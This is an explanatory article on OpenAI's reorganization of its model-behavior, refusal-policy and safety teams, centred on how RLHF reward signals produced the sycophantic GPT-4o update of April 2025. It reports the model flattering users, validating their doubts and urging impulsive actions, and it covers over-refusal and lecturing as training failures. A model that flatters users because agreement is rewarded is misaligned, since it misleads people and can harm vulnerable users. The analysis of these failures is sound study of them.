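# Moving AI model-behavior and policy teams into the groups that train and ship models

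## What these teams do and who counts as safety staff

Companies that build large AI models employ people to decide how those models should treat the public. Some work on a model's tone and honesty, some write the rules on what it should refuse, and others study how it affects users and institutions once it is widely used. Between 2022 and 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Meta all reorganized these staff, mostly by moving them closer to the groups that train models or run products. In the best-documented case, OpenAI moved the roughly 14 researchers on its Model Behavior team into its larger Post Training group in 2025, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI reorganizes research team behind ChatGPT’s personality*.

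Whether such a move shrinks a company's safety staff depends on what the staff do, which depends on how the company shapes its models' behavior.

### How a model acquires its behavior

Companies train models in two stages. In pretraining, a company runs an enormous amount of text through a neural network and adjusts the network until it is good at predicting what comes next. The resulting model has learned a lot and writes fluently, but it has no consistent way of answering questions. It may reply to a question with an answer or with more questions of the same type, since both follow questions on the internet. Post-training then turns the model into an assistant, using examples and feedback to shape how it answers. The group that does this work is usually called post-training too.

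OpenAI described its training procedure in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Engineers first train the model on a broad set of good answers written by people or existing models. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model answers prompts and the training software scores the answers using a set of reward signals, making higher-scoring answers more likely and lower-scoring ones less likely. The signals measure qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The weight on each signal affects how the final model behaves.

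People cannot rate every answer a model writes during training, so companies train a second model to stand in for them. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) sets out the usual recipe, reinforcement learning from human feedback. Crowd-workers see several answers to the same prompt and pick the one they prefer. The second model, known as a reward model or preference model, learns from those choices to give any answer a score, and the assistant then trains to score highly. A standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model, links scores to choices. If answers A and B have scores r_A and r_B, then

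P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

Equal scores mean an even split. A lead of one point means that about 73% of raters would choose A.

If raters slightly prefer answers that agree with them, training can turn that preference into sycophancy, the habit of going along with users' mistaken beliefs. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out how this happens in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. In the idealized case, training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(βr), up to a rescaling, where r is the answer's score and β measures how strongly training favors high scores. As an invented example, suppose a model goes along with a user's mistaken belief half the time, and the reward model scores agreement 0.2 higher than correction, which corresponds to 55 raters in 100 preferring the agreeable answer. After training, the model agrees 73% of the time with β at 5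 and 88% of the time with β at 10. A model that agreed only 1% of the time beforehand would stay under 3% with β at 5, so the effect is largest where the model was unsure to begin with.

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. The company had added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Its early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after releasing it.

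Users' taste for agreement is only part of the explanation, though. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, graded answers in three collections of human preferences. Preferred answers were more agreeable than the alternative more often than they were less agreeable, by 10.6 percentage points in one collection, 8.6 in another and 1.5 in the third. The margin was often largest where the user was right and agreement was correct. The study also found that automated judges reward deference when their grading rules stress values such as supportiveness, and that placing a user's profile directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 points across 14 models. A company that wants less flattery therefore has to look at its raters, grading instructions and memory feature, which may well belong to different teams.

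### Three kinds of team

Model behavior work means deciding and shaping how a model talks to people, including how warm it is, how readily it flatters, how even-handed it is on politics, and how it responds to someone in distress. OpenAI's job advertisement for a *Researcher, Agent Post-Training, Personality* describes a researcher who turns judgments about answers that feel wrong into tests, automatic graders, training examples and better reward models. Other training researchers use these, as do the product teams behind ChatGPT and the coding agent Codex. One person may follow a problem from the first odd answer through to launch. OpenAI also wants the researcher to study which behaviors produce trust, satisfaction and continued use, so the job has commercial as well as protective aims.

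Much of this work refers back to the Model Spec, OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave. It combines rules that users cannot override, such as those against helping to make bombs, with defaults that users can change, such as tone. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI explains that any employee may propose a change and that a broad group from across the company approves the final text. The document usually describes behavior up to three months ahead of what current models do. It guides training and testing, but a model can fail to follow it. For example, the Model Spec already discouraged flattery when the April 2025 update went out.

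Refusal policy is the set of rules on which requests a model declines, answers in part or answers in full. At OpenAI, the model policy team is responsible for it, and another job advertisement, *Model Policy Manager*, places that team in the Safety Systems group. The team mainly writes definitions. For chemistry and biology, it writes a structured list of risks and decides where legitimate science ends and help for a weapon-maker begins. According to a further OpenAI advertisement, these boundaries must be clear enough "to train, evaluate, and enforce". Training staff build the definitions into data before post-training starts, evaluators build them into safety tests before launch, and monitoring staff build them into systems that watch the model for as long as it is in service.

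Societal-impact research is the study of what AI systems do to users, work, politics and institutions. According to its *Societal Impacts* page, Anthropic's team has collected the views of nearly 81,000 users on how they use AI and what they fear from it, and has analyzed millions of interactions to see how much independence people give to AI agents. The team publishes its findings and uses them to change the company's model Claude, create new tests and improve products. In one job advertisement, Anthropic describes a researcher who studies real usage with an analysis tool named Clio and then builds tests of whether Claude responds safely. Most of this happens after a launch and affects the next model, so it is probably the easiest of these kinds of work to postpone when a release date is close.

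### Why "safety" and "capabilities" do not sort the work

People in AI often divide research into capabilities work, which makes models stronger or more useful, and safety work, which keeps them from doing harm. Post-training does not divide that way, and a change OpenAI made for GPT-5 shows why.

Consider a user who asks for the exact current, battery and wiring needed to ignite a small firework charge from 25 meters. The user may run firework displays, or may be building a bomb. Under OpenAI's older training, a model guessed the user's intent and then either answered in full or refused. Its o3 model answered this question in full, and refused a slightly more sinister wording that asked for the same facts. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, replaced that yes-or-no choice with a reward based on the answer itself:

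reward = helpfulness × safety,

with both scores between 0 and 1. A dangerous answer earns nothing however useful it is. A bare refusal is safe but scores perhaps 0.1 for helpfulness, so it earns 0.1. General guidance and a pointer to the manufacturer's manual might earn 0.6. (The scores here are illustrative.) The model learns to give as much help as the policy allows.

To isolate the effect of the new reward, the OpenAI team trained two versions of a model that differed only in their safety training and tested them on about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT traffic, with four answers to each. The version trained with the new reward was safer on ambiguous requests and about as safe on the rest. Its safe answers were also more helpful. On malicious requests they scored more than a point higher on a four-point scale, because this version offered alternatives where the other only refused. One formula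 improved both safety and helpfulness, a result that a product manager and a safety researcher would both want.

Changes to tone can do the reverse. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, trained five models to sound warmer and then asked them factual and medical questions. Error rates rose by 7.4 percentage points on average, and by 11 points when the user had stated a false belief. The same training with cold, neutral answers did not cause a comparable rise in errors, so warmth was the likely cause. The warm models still refused harmful requests as often as before, and scores on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics barely changed, except for one small model. A team checking only refusals and general ability would have missed the loss of accuracy. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* reports more broadly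 that gains in safety can reduce accuracy and that no framework exists for settling such trade-offs.

*Safetywashing* (2024) compared dozens of models and found that scores on many safety benchmarks rise with general capability and computing power, so a company can present a more capable model as a safer one. The paper proposes reserving the word "safety" for research goals that researchers can measure separately from general capability gains. The GPT-5 experiment partly meets that standard because the two versions had the same architecture and pretraining. But the standard is little help in classifying employees, since whoever built the experiment's reward was working on both of its factors at the same time.

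Job titles are not much better as a guide to who works on safety. MATS Research, which trains newcomers to AI safety, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and found that frontier companies separate technical safety research from the work of building safety measures into live models. The people building these measures have to reduce harmful answers without making the model worse at tasks such as coding or following instructions. Companies fill these posts largely from their existing engineers, so someone who makes models safer every day may never have been on a team with "safety" in its name.

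### Who decides and who gets counted

A team's reporting line is the chain of managers who set its priorities, budget and promotions. It can change without anyone moving desks or taking on different tasks. According to The Next Web, OpenAI's safety teams began reporting in July 2026 to a vice president in charge of both research and safety. Much of the argument about such changes concerns capability leaders, managers judged mainly on making models stronger or products more widely used. A team under a capability leader may get more influence over training, but its warnings may also go first to the person with the most to lose from a delay.

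Launch authority is the formal power to delay, block or attach conditions to a model's release. It need not follow the reporting line, and outsiders often cannot tell who holds it. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a graded review of nine companies, urges OpenAI to end its leadership's power to override the Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that reviews severe risks. The reviewers could not establish which internal body at Google DeepMind, if any, can halt a release independently of the executives.

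The April 2025 episode shows how lacking this power affects staff who raise concerns. Before the launch, some of OpenAI's expert testers reported that the new GPT-4o felt slightly off, but the company's automated tests looked good and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. OpenAI gave more weight to the tests and user feedback and launched the model. It later called this the wrong decision and promised to treat personality and other behavior problems as grounds for blocking a release. That promise raised the standing of model behavior work without moving any staff between teams, though OpenAI did not say who would make that decision.

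Safety headcount is the number of people a company, journalist or researcher counts as working on safety. Published figures can be rough. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, estimated that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight. Some counts use full-time equivalents (FTEs), so two people who each spend half their time on safety count as one. A team of 14 who spend half the week reducing flattery and the other half making the model more pleasant to use could be counted as 14 people or 7 FTEs, and a researcher who goes only by team names might record none.

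### Moving, scattering and abolishing

Reports of reorganizations tend to conflate three events. A company can move a team intact, so that its members stay together and keep their task but the managers above them change, as OpenAI largely did with its Model Behavior researchers. It can scatter a team, so that the members stay at the company but join separate groups and lose their shared agenda and manager. Or it can abolish a team by ending its task, whether the members leave or take up unrelated work.

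The word "disbanded" can mean either of the last two. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* describes a case of scattering, in which the company transferred seven employees to other teams. Their old work may or may not have gone with them. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* presents one argument for scattering, which is that a central risk team can become a place where warnings are filed and forgotten. Specialists spread among the builders might catch a problem sooner, if someone still has the job of looking for it.

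Abolishing a safety team leaves a company with fewer people on the task, and scattering its members at least makes them hard to find. It is harder to say whether a company has less safety staff after it moves a whole team into a group that trains and ships models. The same researchers write the same tests and graders, now closer to the reward signals they want to change, and a count by name would be the same as before. But the move changes who sets their priorities and who hears their objections when a launch is near.

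## OpenAI's Model Behavior team joins Post-Training, 2025

### The team before the move

Joanne Jang, who had earlier worked on OpenAI's early image generator DALL-E 2, was the founding leader of Model Behavior, the research team that shaped the personality of its models. According to TechBriefly's *OpenAI merges Model Behavior team into Post Training* (2025), which relays TechCrunch's reporting, the team contributed to every OpenAI model from GPT-4 onward, including GPT-5. It worked on reducing sycophancy and political bias and helped define OpenAI's position on whether its models are conscious.

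The question of whether ChatGPT is conscious shows the kind of work the team does. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI leaves the question of AI consciousness consciously unanswered*, Jang thinks people have always attributed human traits to objects such as cars and robot vacuum cleaners, but ChatGPT differs because it replies, picks up the user's tone and remembers earlier remarks. OpenAI declined to give a definite answer and called this the more responsible approach. No benchmark could have shown whether that was right, so someone had to decide what a good answer would be and then get the model to give it.

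Even before the merger, Model Behavior was partly a product team, because it had also made ChatGPT friendlier. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation that drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, credits the team with helping to turn a cautious, robotic chatbot into a warm and empathetic one. The team also had to keep the model from flattering people. These two jobs seem to conflict, since Ibrahim and colleagues found that models trained to be warmer were more willing to agree with false beliefs.

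### How a judgment about tone reached a model

In April 2025 a user jokingly asked ChatGPT whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and the chatbot replied that it "has potential". If a researcher on the team thought this was a bad answer, it would take several steps to get the model to answer differently.

The Model Spec already set out what the model should do in this case. Fortune pointed out during the April episode that, under the Spec, the model was supposed to avoid sycophancy on subjective questions as well as factual ones, because it "erodes trust". The Spec also sets how firmly the model should hold each default. OpenAI explained in 2026 that the model may adapt its tone and style to the conversation without being asked, but may depart from truthfulness and objectivity only when explicitly instructed. A user who writes in jokes may therefore get jokes back, but the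 verdict on the café should stay the same unless the user asks for a different one, perhaps for a comedy sketch.

Short sample exchanges illustrate the rules, usually by pairing a good answer with a bad one. In one, a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company. The good answer provides it, while the bad one first asks the user to think about the ethics. The rules forbid lecturing as well as flattery, so a researcher who wants a blunter model has to avoid making it lecture users. The October edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) lists three company goals: empowering developers and users, preventing serious harm, and protecting OpenAI's "license to operate" from legal and reputational damage. A flattering model can appear to serve the first goal for quite a while before it damages the other two.

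The example answers on which the new model trains come next. A good reply to the café question might play along with the joke, observe that most people pour soggy cereal down the sink, and ask what the user has in mind. Examples go out of date, since an answer that looked ideal two years ago may look gushing now. OpenAI's job advertisement for personality researchers includes updating older training data as the company's idea of good behavior changes.

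Examples cover only the questions somebody thought of, but reinforcement learning extends the lesson because its reward signals score whatever the model writes. At this stage the researcher can build a grader that marks down unearned praise, or argue for giving an existing signal more weight. In the OpenAI Podcast's *Shaping Model Behavior in GPT-5.1* (2025), a research lead from post-training describes making many subtle adjustments to the reward settings to hit the team's targets without losing qualities that users value, such as warmth. On the same program, a product manager for model behavior explains that if OpenAI had simply trained its models never to use em dashes, users who wanted one could no longer have got it. A blanket penalty on praise would similarly prevent the model from praising good work.

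OpenAI then tests the model with offline evaluations, which are large sets of prepared questions. Internal experts also spend a lot of time talking to it, in sessions known informally as "vibe checks". OpenAI describes these experts as experienced model designers who have absorbed the Model Spec. They can catch faults that nobody wrote a test for, but their findings are opinions.

The last step is release review. In spring 2025 the evaluations that could block a launch dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI also checked answers on high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. It was extending its tests to hallucination (made-up facts) and deception, but used these more to track progress than to stop a release. The blocking tests did not cover flattery of sincere users who asked for an opinion. After the safety checks, OpenAI ran an A/B test, giving the new model to a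 small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of other users.

Researchers who act early in this chain can change the model directly, for example by adjusting a reward signal, so they depend less on persuading people at the end. A tester who thinks the model seems off has to convince whoever decides on the launch. Hill and Valentino-DeVries place the Model Behavior team at this later stage, in the vibe check.

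### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI published two accounts of the episode. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company explained that it had wanted a default personality that felt more intuitive, but had put too much weight on short-term feedback and too little on how people's use of ChatGPT develops over time. The second account, published May 2, describes more causes of the failure, and the New York Times reporting covers the people involved.

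OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o since launching it in ChatGPT in May 2024, all focused on personality and helpfulness. For each one, engineers tested many small training changes separately and combined them in a single model. For the April update they built many candidates, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, and kept the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety. One of these, which staff called HH, was the clear favorite in A/B tests. Four employees told the reporters that users preferred its answers and were more likely to return to it daily.

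Return visits had become an important measure under Nick Turley, who oversaw the update and had come to OpenAI from product jobs at Dropbox and Instacart. He recalled that closely tracking usage was controversial when the company began doing it in early 2023, because researchers did not see why usage mattered. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) rejects time spent and clicks as measures of success but keeps daily, weekly and monthly returns, on the ground that people come back to a useful product. People also come back to a product that flatters them, and a return rate cannot distinguish between the two reasons.

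HH combined changes to ChatGPT's handling of user feedback, its memory and the freshness of its data, each of which had looked beneficial by itself. An invented example shows how such changes can add up. Suppose the main reward signal scores a candid answer 0.4 above a flattering one, and the model starts out equally likely to give either. Under the formula in the previous section, with β at 10, training leaves a model that flatters 2% of the time. Now suppose three changes each happen to favor flattery by 0.15. Engineers who test each change separately see flattery rise to 8%, which they could easily miss. Two of the changes together raise it to 27%, and all three raise it to 62%, because flattery then has the higher score.

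A test for flattery in the combined model would still show 62%, but OpenAI's release process did not include one. Its researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot and its habit of mirroring users, but none of that work was yet part of the launch checks. Hill and Valentino-DeVries note that Anthropic had built an evaluation for sycophancy in 2022.

The A/B test was a poor substitute. OpenAI says it compares metrics such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns in these tests. It had also trained HH on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings through the new reward signal. Users who rewarded agreeable answers in the training data were likely to reward them again in the trial, so the good result was partly a sign that the training had worked and only weak evidence that the answers were good for users.

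The remaining check was the vibe check, and accounts of it differ. Some of OpenAI's expert testers were worried about the change in tone and style, but the company said nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. A member of Model Behavior told the Times that the team had thought HH seemed off. The Times reported that the model was too eager to keep the conversation going and validated users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

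Both versions could be true if the Slack discussion never reached the formal test results, and OpenAI concedes that staff had been talking about sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time. But the two versions point to different remedies. If the experts sensed a problem but could not name it, OpenAI mainly needed a better test. If they had named it, the people deciding on the launch gave a specific warning less weight than the usage figures. The Times version is more detailed, but it relies partly on unnamed employees, at least one of whom had a reason to defend the team's record.

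OpenAI trusted its automated tests and A/B results over its testers' vibe checks, and later regretted it. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, thought this was the biggest mistake, though it is easier to see in hindsight. Testers who spend weeks with a new model will probably dislike something about most versions, so a company that blocked a release whenever they had doubts would release very little. Neither of OpenAI's accounts indicates how often such doubts had proved right before, and the company had no way to tell these doubts from the usual ones.

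The rollout began on Thursday, April 24 and finished on Friday. Complaints started immediately, and by Sunday the company had decided to withdraw HH. Late that night engineers changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. This quickly removed much of the flattery without retraining. The full return to the previous version began on Monday and took about 24 hours.

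The previous version, called GG internally, dated from late March. OpenAI described it as more balanced, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, had just written on X that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company didn't go back further because it would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding. If so, OpenAI knowingly kept some of the flattery to preserve those gains, even while the problem was getting widespread attention.

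The reporters found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. HH was fully live for only a few days, so it is unlikely to account for most of these cases. More worryingly, milder flattery over months may have done more damage than the version everybody noticed.

OpenAI promised to approve model behavior explicitly before each launch and to let behavior problems block a release even when A/B results looked good. It also promised to test for sycophancy, to let volunteers try models early in some cases, and to include known limitations in release notes. The company had realized that many people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, and it said this use would become a more meaningful part of its safety work. In May 2025, OpenAI was therefore describing much of the Model Behavior team's work as a safety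 matter. Three months later, it put the team under the head of post-training.

### The August memo

Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told staff in an August 2025 memo that the Model Behavior team, with roughly 14 researchers, would join the much larger Post Training group and report to its lead, Max Schwarzer. TechCrunch saw the memo, and an OpenAI spokesperson confirmed the change. According to TechBriefly, Chen's reason was that a model's personality had become a critical factor in its development, and the merger would bring the team closer to core model development.

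The flattery problem of April 2025 offers some support for this. It came from the reward signals, and a behavior researcher who works beside the people who weight those signals can object to a new one before the model is finished. Acting on the objection then takes an engineer an afternoon, but after the A/B test it means giving up a release that users already like.

It is less clear that distance from the trainers was the problem. The team tried HH before launch and disliked it, but it had no measurement strong enough to outweigh the usage figures and no authority to stop the launch. A new manager provides neither. Schwarzer's group existed to improve models across the board, so he would normally want a finished update to go out. He might still have listened carefully to the newcomers, but that would have depended on him. TechBriefly's account of the memo contains nothing about who would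 give the explicit approval of model behavior that OpenAI had promised in May.

Jang left the team at the same time. After nearly four years at the company, she became general manager of OAI Labs, a new research group that reported to Chen and was responsible for "inventing and prototyping new interfaces for how people collaborate with AI". She wanted to get beyond chat, which she associated with companionship, and beyond agents, with their emphasis on autonomy. She described AI systems as instruments for thinking, making and learning. Asked about working with Jony Ive, Apple's former design chief, on AI devices, she was open to the idea but expected to start with the research areas she knew best.

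Her departure matters for judging the transfer because a team of 14 inside a larger group needs someone senior to argue for giving its work priority. The researchers moved together and kept their subject, but the person who had built the team was gone. She had also answered questions on Reddit that spring about ChatGPT's flattery, as TechRadar's *ChatGPT could have multiple preset personalities* recounts.

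### What followed

OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025. *Introducing GPT‑5* (OpenAI, 2025) describes it as a unified system that chooses between responding quickly and thinking for longer. OpenAI reported lower rates of sycophancy than before, and many users complained that the model was cold. Some felt they had lost a friend. The company restored access to GPT-4o and then released an update to make GPT-5 warmer without making it more sycophantic. The drop in sycophancy came before the merger, since OpenAI trained GPT-5 while Model Behavior was still a separate team.

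Much of the explanation for the coldness, given later on the December podcast, concerned how the system handled conversations rather than the model's manners. The product manager for model behavior said the system had been carrying forward too little of what users had said earlier. If someone mentioned having a bad day, the model might lose track of it ten turns later. GPT-5 also switched automatically between a quick chat model and a slower reasoning model with a different style, so a user talking through that bad day might mention a cancer diagnosis and get a clinical reply from the reasoning model. With GPT-5.1, in November, OpenAI carried more of the conversation forward, made the model follow users' standing instructions more reliably, and added settings for style.

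This complicates Chen's reasoning a little, because if users judge personality by memory, switching and even response speed, much of it lies outside post-training. The move put behavior researchers closer to the reward signals but did not obviously bring them closer to the staff who decide how much of a conversation the model receives.

Commercial pressure grew over the same months. In October, Hill and Valentino-DeVries report, Turley declared a "Code Orange" to all employees. He wrote that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that users were not connecting with the new, safer chatbot. An accompanying memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. By mid-October Altman was saying that the company had mitigated the serious mental health problems and could let ChatGPT be friendlier. Users could now pick a personality such as "candid", "quirky" or "friendly".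 When the November update also made the default warmer, Axios' *ChatGPT learns to charm* (2025) warned that more humanlike chatbots could increase unhealthy attachment. The merger had little to do with the choice of personalities, since OpenAI had promised a choice of defaults in its first account of the April episode.

The research lead on the podcast also mentioned that her team works on what OpenAI calls user signals research, which means training reward models on data from real ChatGPT use, partly to work out what people intend. A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, and a model of what the user wanted should be a better guide than a raw count of thumbs. But this kind of data also helped make GPT-4o flatter users. If the merger did any good, it should show in this work, because people who watched HH go wrong are now in the group that builds the next such signal.

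Some safety results from this period look good. In October 2025, Common Sense Media and Stanford psychiatrists found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems and giving advice suited to the condition, although it still missed harmful patterns that built up over long conversations. However, much of the reported work on vulnerable users came from Safety Systems, a different group under Johannes Heidecke. His staff also estimated that 0.07% of users, about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania.

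The broadest later measure of general model behavior is a set of tests that OpenAI published in March 2026, which uses a small number of examples to cover as many statements in the Model Spec as possible. In these tests, newer models comply with the Spec more often than older ones. OpenAI attributes a small part of the difference to judging old models by newer rules and considers the rest a real improvement.

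None of this evidence can isolate the effect of the merger. In the same few months OpenAI turned its default chat model into a reasoning model, expanded its mental health safeguards, faced a wrongful-death suit from the parents of a teenager and set a target for user growth. Any of these could have made ChatGPT more or less likely to flatter users, and there is no comparison case in which the team stayed separate. Better evidence would be the results of a single sycophancy test run unchanged on every release, together with a record of each launch that behavior staff objected to and what the company then did. OpenAI could publish the test results without much trouble, but only the record of objections would show whether the team's warnings have more influence now than they did in April 2025.

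Within a year of the memo, OpenAI had lost both Jang, who founded the team, and Schwarzer, the manager who had taken it over. Schwarzer, by then a vice president of research, announced in March 2026 that he was leaving for Anthropic to return to hands-on work on reinforcement learning, according to exchange4media's *OpenAI’s VP of Research Max Schwarzer joins Anthropic* (2026). By July, Platformer's *OpenAI's big launch — and bigger departure* was listing Jang among the year's departures.

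### The job after the merger

OpenAI's job advertisements for personality researchers give the best view of what the work has become. Two nearly identical versions exist, both undated. One offers $295,000 to $445,000 plus equity, and the other, *Agent Post-Training, Personality*, offers $380,000 to $500,000. Such high pay for work on tone suggests that Chen meant what he wrote about its importance.

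The job is in Agent Post-Training, the group that trains the models behind OpenAI's agents, which use tools and computers to carry out tasks. OpenAI wants those agents to be "exceptional collaborators" and defines personality broadly. An agent with a good personality understands what the user is trying to do, asks useful questions, takes initiative at the right moment and "handles disagreement honestly". Handling disagreement honestly includes resisting sycophancy. The listing does not use the words "sycophancy" or "political bias", and it does not mention users in distress.

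Candidates should be excited by "ambiguous capability problems", in which the signal is noisy and the failures are qualitative. This describes April 2025 rather well. The signal was noisy, the failure was one of tone, and the fix combined training, tests and product changes. But OpenAI classes this as a capability problem. Apart from the company boilerplate at the end, the word "safety" appears once in the job posting, in a list of those the researcher must work well with: researchers, engineers, product teams, designers, domain experts, human-data teams "and safety boundaries". Everything else on the list is a group of people, so the phrase probably means the staff who set the boundaries. Either way, safety is listed as something the personality team has to deal with, alongside design and product.

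The advertisement's wording is weak evidence of what the job involves. Companies write advertisements to attract applicants, and people who like building things may respond better to "capability" than to "safety". The person hired could spend the first month working on a grader for unearned praise, which is the kind of work Jang's researchers did.

The wording matters more when good collaboration conflicts with the user's welfare. If an agent praises broken code, the programmer gets a worse result, and a team devoted to excellent collaborators will fix that without being told to. But if a lonely person enjoys the flattery, comes back every day and rates the conversations highly, then by most of the signals the advertisement mentions, such as satisfaction and continued use, that person has an excellent collaborator. Somebody has to overrule those signals, and they need a rule to justify it.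 Many such rules come from the model policy team, which worked in Safety Systems, outside the group the Model Behavior researchers had joined.

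## OpenAI puts refusal-policy and safety staff under its research chief, 2026

When the Model Behavior researchers joined Post-Training in 2025, the staff who wrote OpenAI's refusal rules stayed in Safety Systems under Johannes Heidecke. Within a year, OpenAI had moved its safety teams into its research organization, so both groups worked under the same executive. By then Heidecke was leaving, and the founder of the refusal-policy team had gone to a competitor.

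### The model policy team

Andrea Vallone spent three years at OpenAI, where she founded the model policy team and contributed to GPT-4, GPT-5 and the company's reasoning models, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI safety researcher joins Anthropic's alignment team*. Her team wrote rules, and much of its research dealt with how to train models to follow them.

One method was rule-based rewards, which Vallone, Heidecke and colleagues published in 2024. Crowd-workers who compare two refusals often disagree about what a good refusal sounds like, and every change of policy means collecting their ratings again. So the researchers broke the policy into small statements that a language model could check, such as "the answer declines the request" or "the answer lectures the user". The training score for an answer then becomes

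total reward = preference score + w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + …

Each f is the checking model's estimate of how likely a statement is to be true of the answer. Each w is a weight, positive for features the policy wants and negative for those it forbids. In an invented example, raters slightly prefer a refusal with a short moral lecture, giving it a preference score of 1.0 against 0.8 for a plain refusal. Both answers gain 0.5 for declining, but the one with the lecture loses 0.8 for lecturing, so the plain refusal scores 1.3 and the other 0.7. If the company later decides to allow a little moral advice, staff change a weight and retrain. Vallone also worked on the GPT-5 reward, which multiplied helpfulness by safety. So did Saachi Jain, who would later run Safety Systems.

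During 2025 Vallone led research on how a model should respond to people who show signs of emotional dependence or mental illness. Some users, including teenagers, had taken their own lives after conversations with chatbots, and several families had sued. Refusal rules fit these conversations badly because users often ask for nothing that a policy would forbid. For example, a man might write that his neighbors are sending him messages through the radio and ask how he should reply. Refusing would leave him alone with the belief and helping him would confirm it, so the policy has to describe another answer, perhaps one that takes his fear seriously, avoids agreeing that the messages are real and encourages him to talk to someone he trusts.

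In late October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% had conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. OpenAI had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so each 0.15% group was about 1.2 million people, though the groups can overlap.

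To get these figures, OpenAI's staff worked with clinicians to write detailed descriptions of each kind of conversation, including the answers they wanted and did not want, and then estimated how much real traffic matched. OpenAI warned that the conversations were so rare that small differences in method could change the numbers a lot. For example, if 0.05% of users truly show signs of psychosis or mania, and a detector finds all of them but also wrongly flags one in every 5,000 other users, it will report 0.07%, or 560,000 people, 160,000 of them by mistake. A detector can also miss people because it has only what they type, so someone who is very ill but asks ChatGPT for recipes will not appear in the figures.

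OpenAI used the same descriptions to train and test an update to GPT-5. More than 170 clinicians contributed, and some of them graded over 1,800 answers on serious mental health situations. The updated model gave 39% to 52% fewer undesirable answers than GPT-4o, depending on the subject, though the clinicians agreed with one another in only 71% to 77% of cases. In OpenAI's automated tests on hard conversations about suicide and self-harm, 91% of the new model's answers complied with the policy, up from 77% for the previous GPT-5. These automated results are weaker evidence than the clinicians' grades, because a company that writes the rule, the training examples and the test will tend to find improvement. The clinicians provided a second opinion, although OpenAI had recruited them.

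Vallone told colleagues that same month that she was leaving. According to WIRED's *A Research Leader Behind ChatGPT's Mental Health Work Is Leaving OpenAI*, she was due to go at the end of the year. A spokesperson said that OpenAI was looking for a replacement and that the team would report directly to Heidecke in the meantime. This removed a layer of management above the team, but the team also lost the person best placed to argue for its work, much as Model Behavior had when Joanne Jang left it.

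Vallone went to Anthropic's alignment team, which studies the risks that come from models themselves, under Jan Leike. Leike had led safety research at OpenAI until May 2024 and complained on leaving that safety had come second to products. OpenAI kept the policies and test sets that Vallone's team had built, but it lost the person who knew why the team had drawn each line where it did. That knowledge is harder to replace because there was little earlier work in the field.

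### March 2026: safety moves into Research

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, oversaw its safety teams directly until March 2026, when they moved into Research under Mark Chen, the chief research officer. Chen had written the memo on Model Behavior in August 2025.

The change put the researchers who shaped how ChatGPT talks in the same organization as the staff who wrote its rules on refusals and distress, which the Model Behavior move had not done. If a grader for warmth conflicted with a policy on emotional dependence, Chen could now settle it. Previously, the disagreement might have had to go to Altman.

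The drawback is that a safety head who reports to the research chief takes objections to a launch to someone responsible for getting the model finished, instead of to the chief executive, who runs the whole company, including its legal and public affairs. How much was lost depends on how Altman had used the role. He was also busy financing and promoting the company, so regular meetings with a research chief who knows the model may be worth more than direct access to him. Outsiders have little evidence on this, because neither Altman's conversations with Heidecke nor their results are public.

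### July 2026: a vice president for research and safety

Four months later OpenAI added another layer of management. WIRED's Maxwell Zeff reported in July that Chen had told staff in a memo that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, a vice president of research and the head of alignment. Her new title was vice president of research and safety. Heidecke told staff that week that he was leaving, and Jain, who had led safety teams at OpenAI, became interim head of safety systems under Glaese.

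Heidecke joined in 2021 as a safety analyst and had run Safety Systems since 2024, when Lilian Weng left to help found Thinking Machines Lab. He left after the reorganization, but Zeff does not report whether that was the reason. Glaese reports to Chen, according to aidatumpoint's newsletter commentary *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*. The chain above the model policy team therefore changed as follows, omitting any successor to Vallone.

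| Period | Chain above the model policy team |
|---|---|
| Until the end of 2025 | Vallone → Heidecke → Altman |
| January to March 2026 | Heidecke → Altman |
| March to July 2026 | Heidecke → Chen → Altman |
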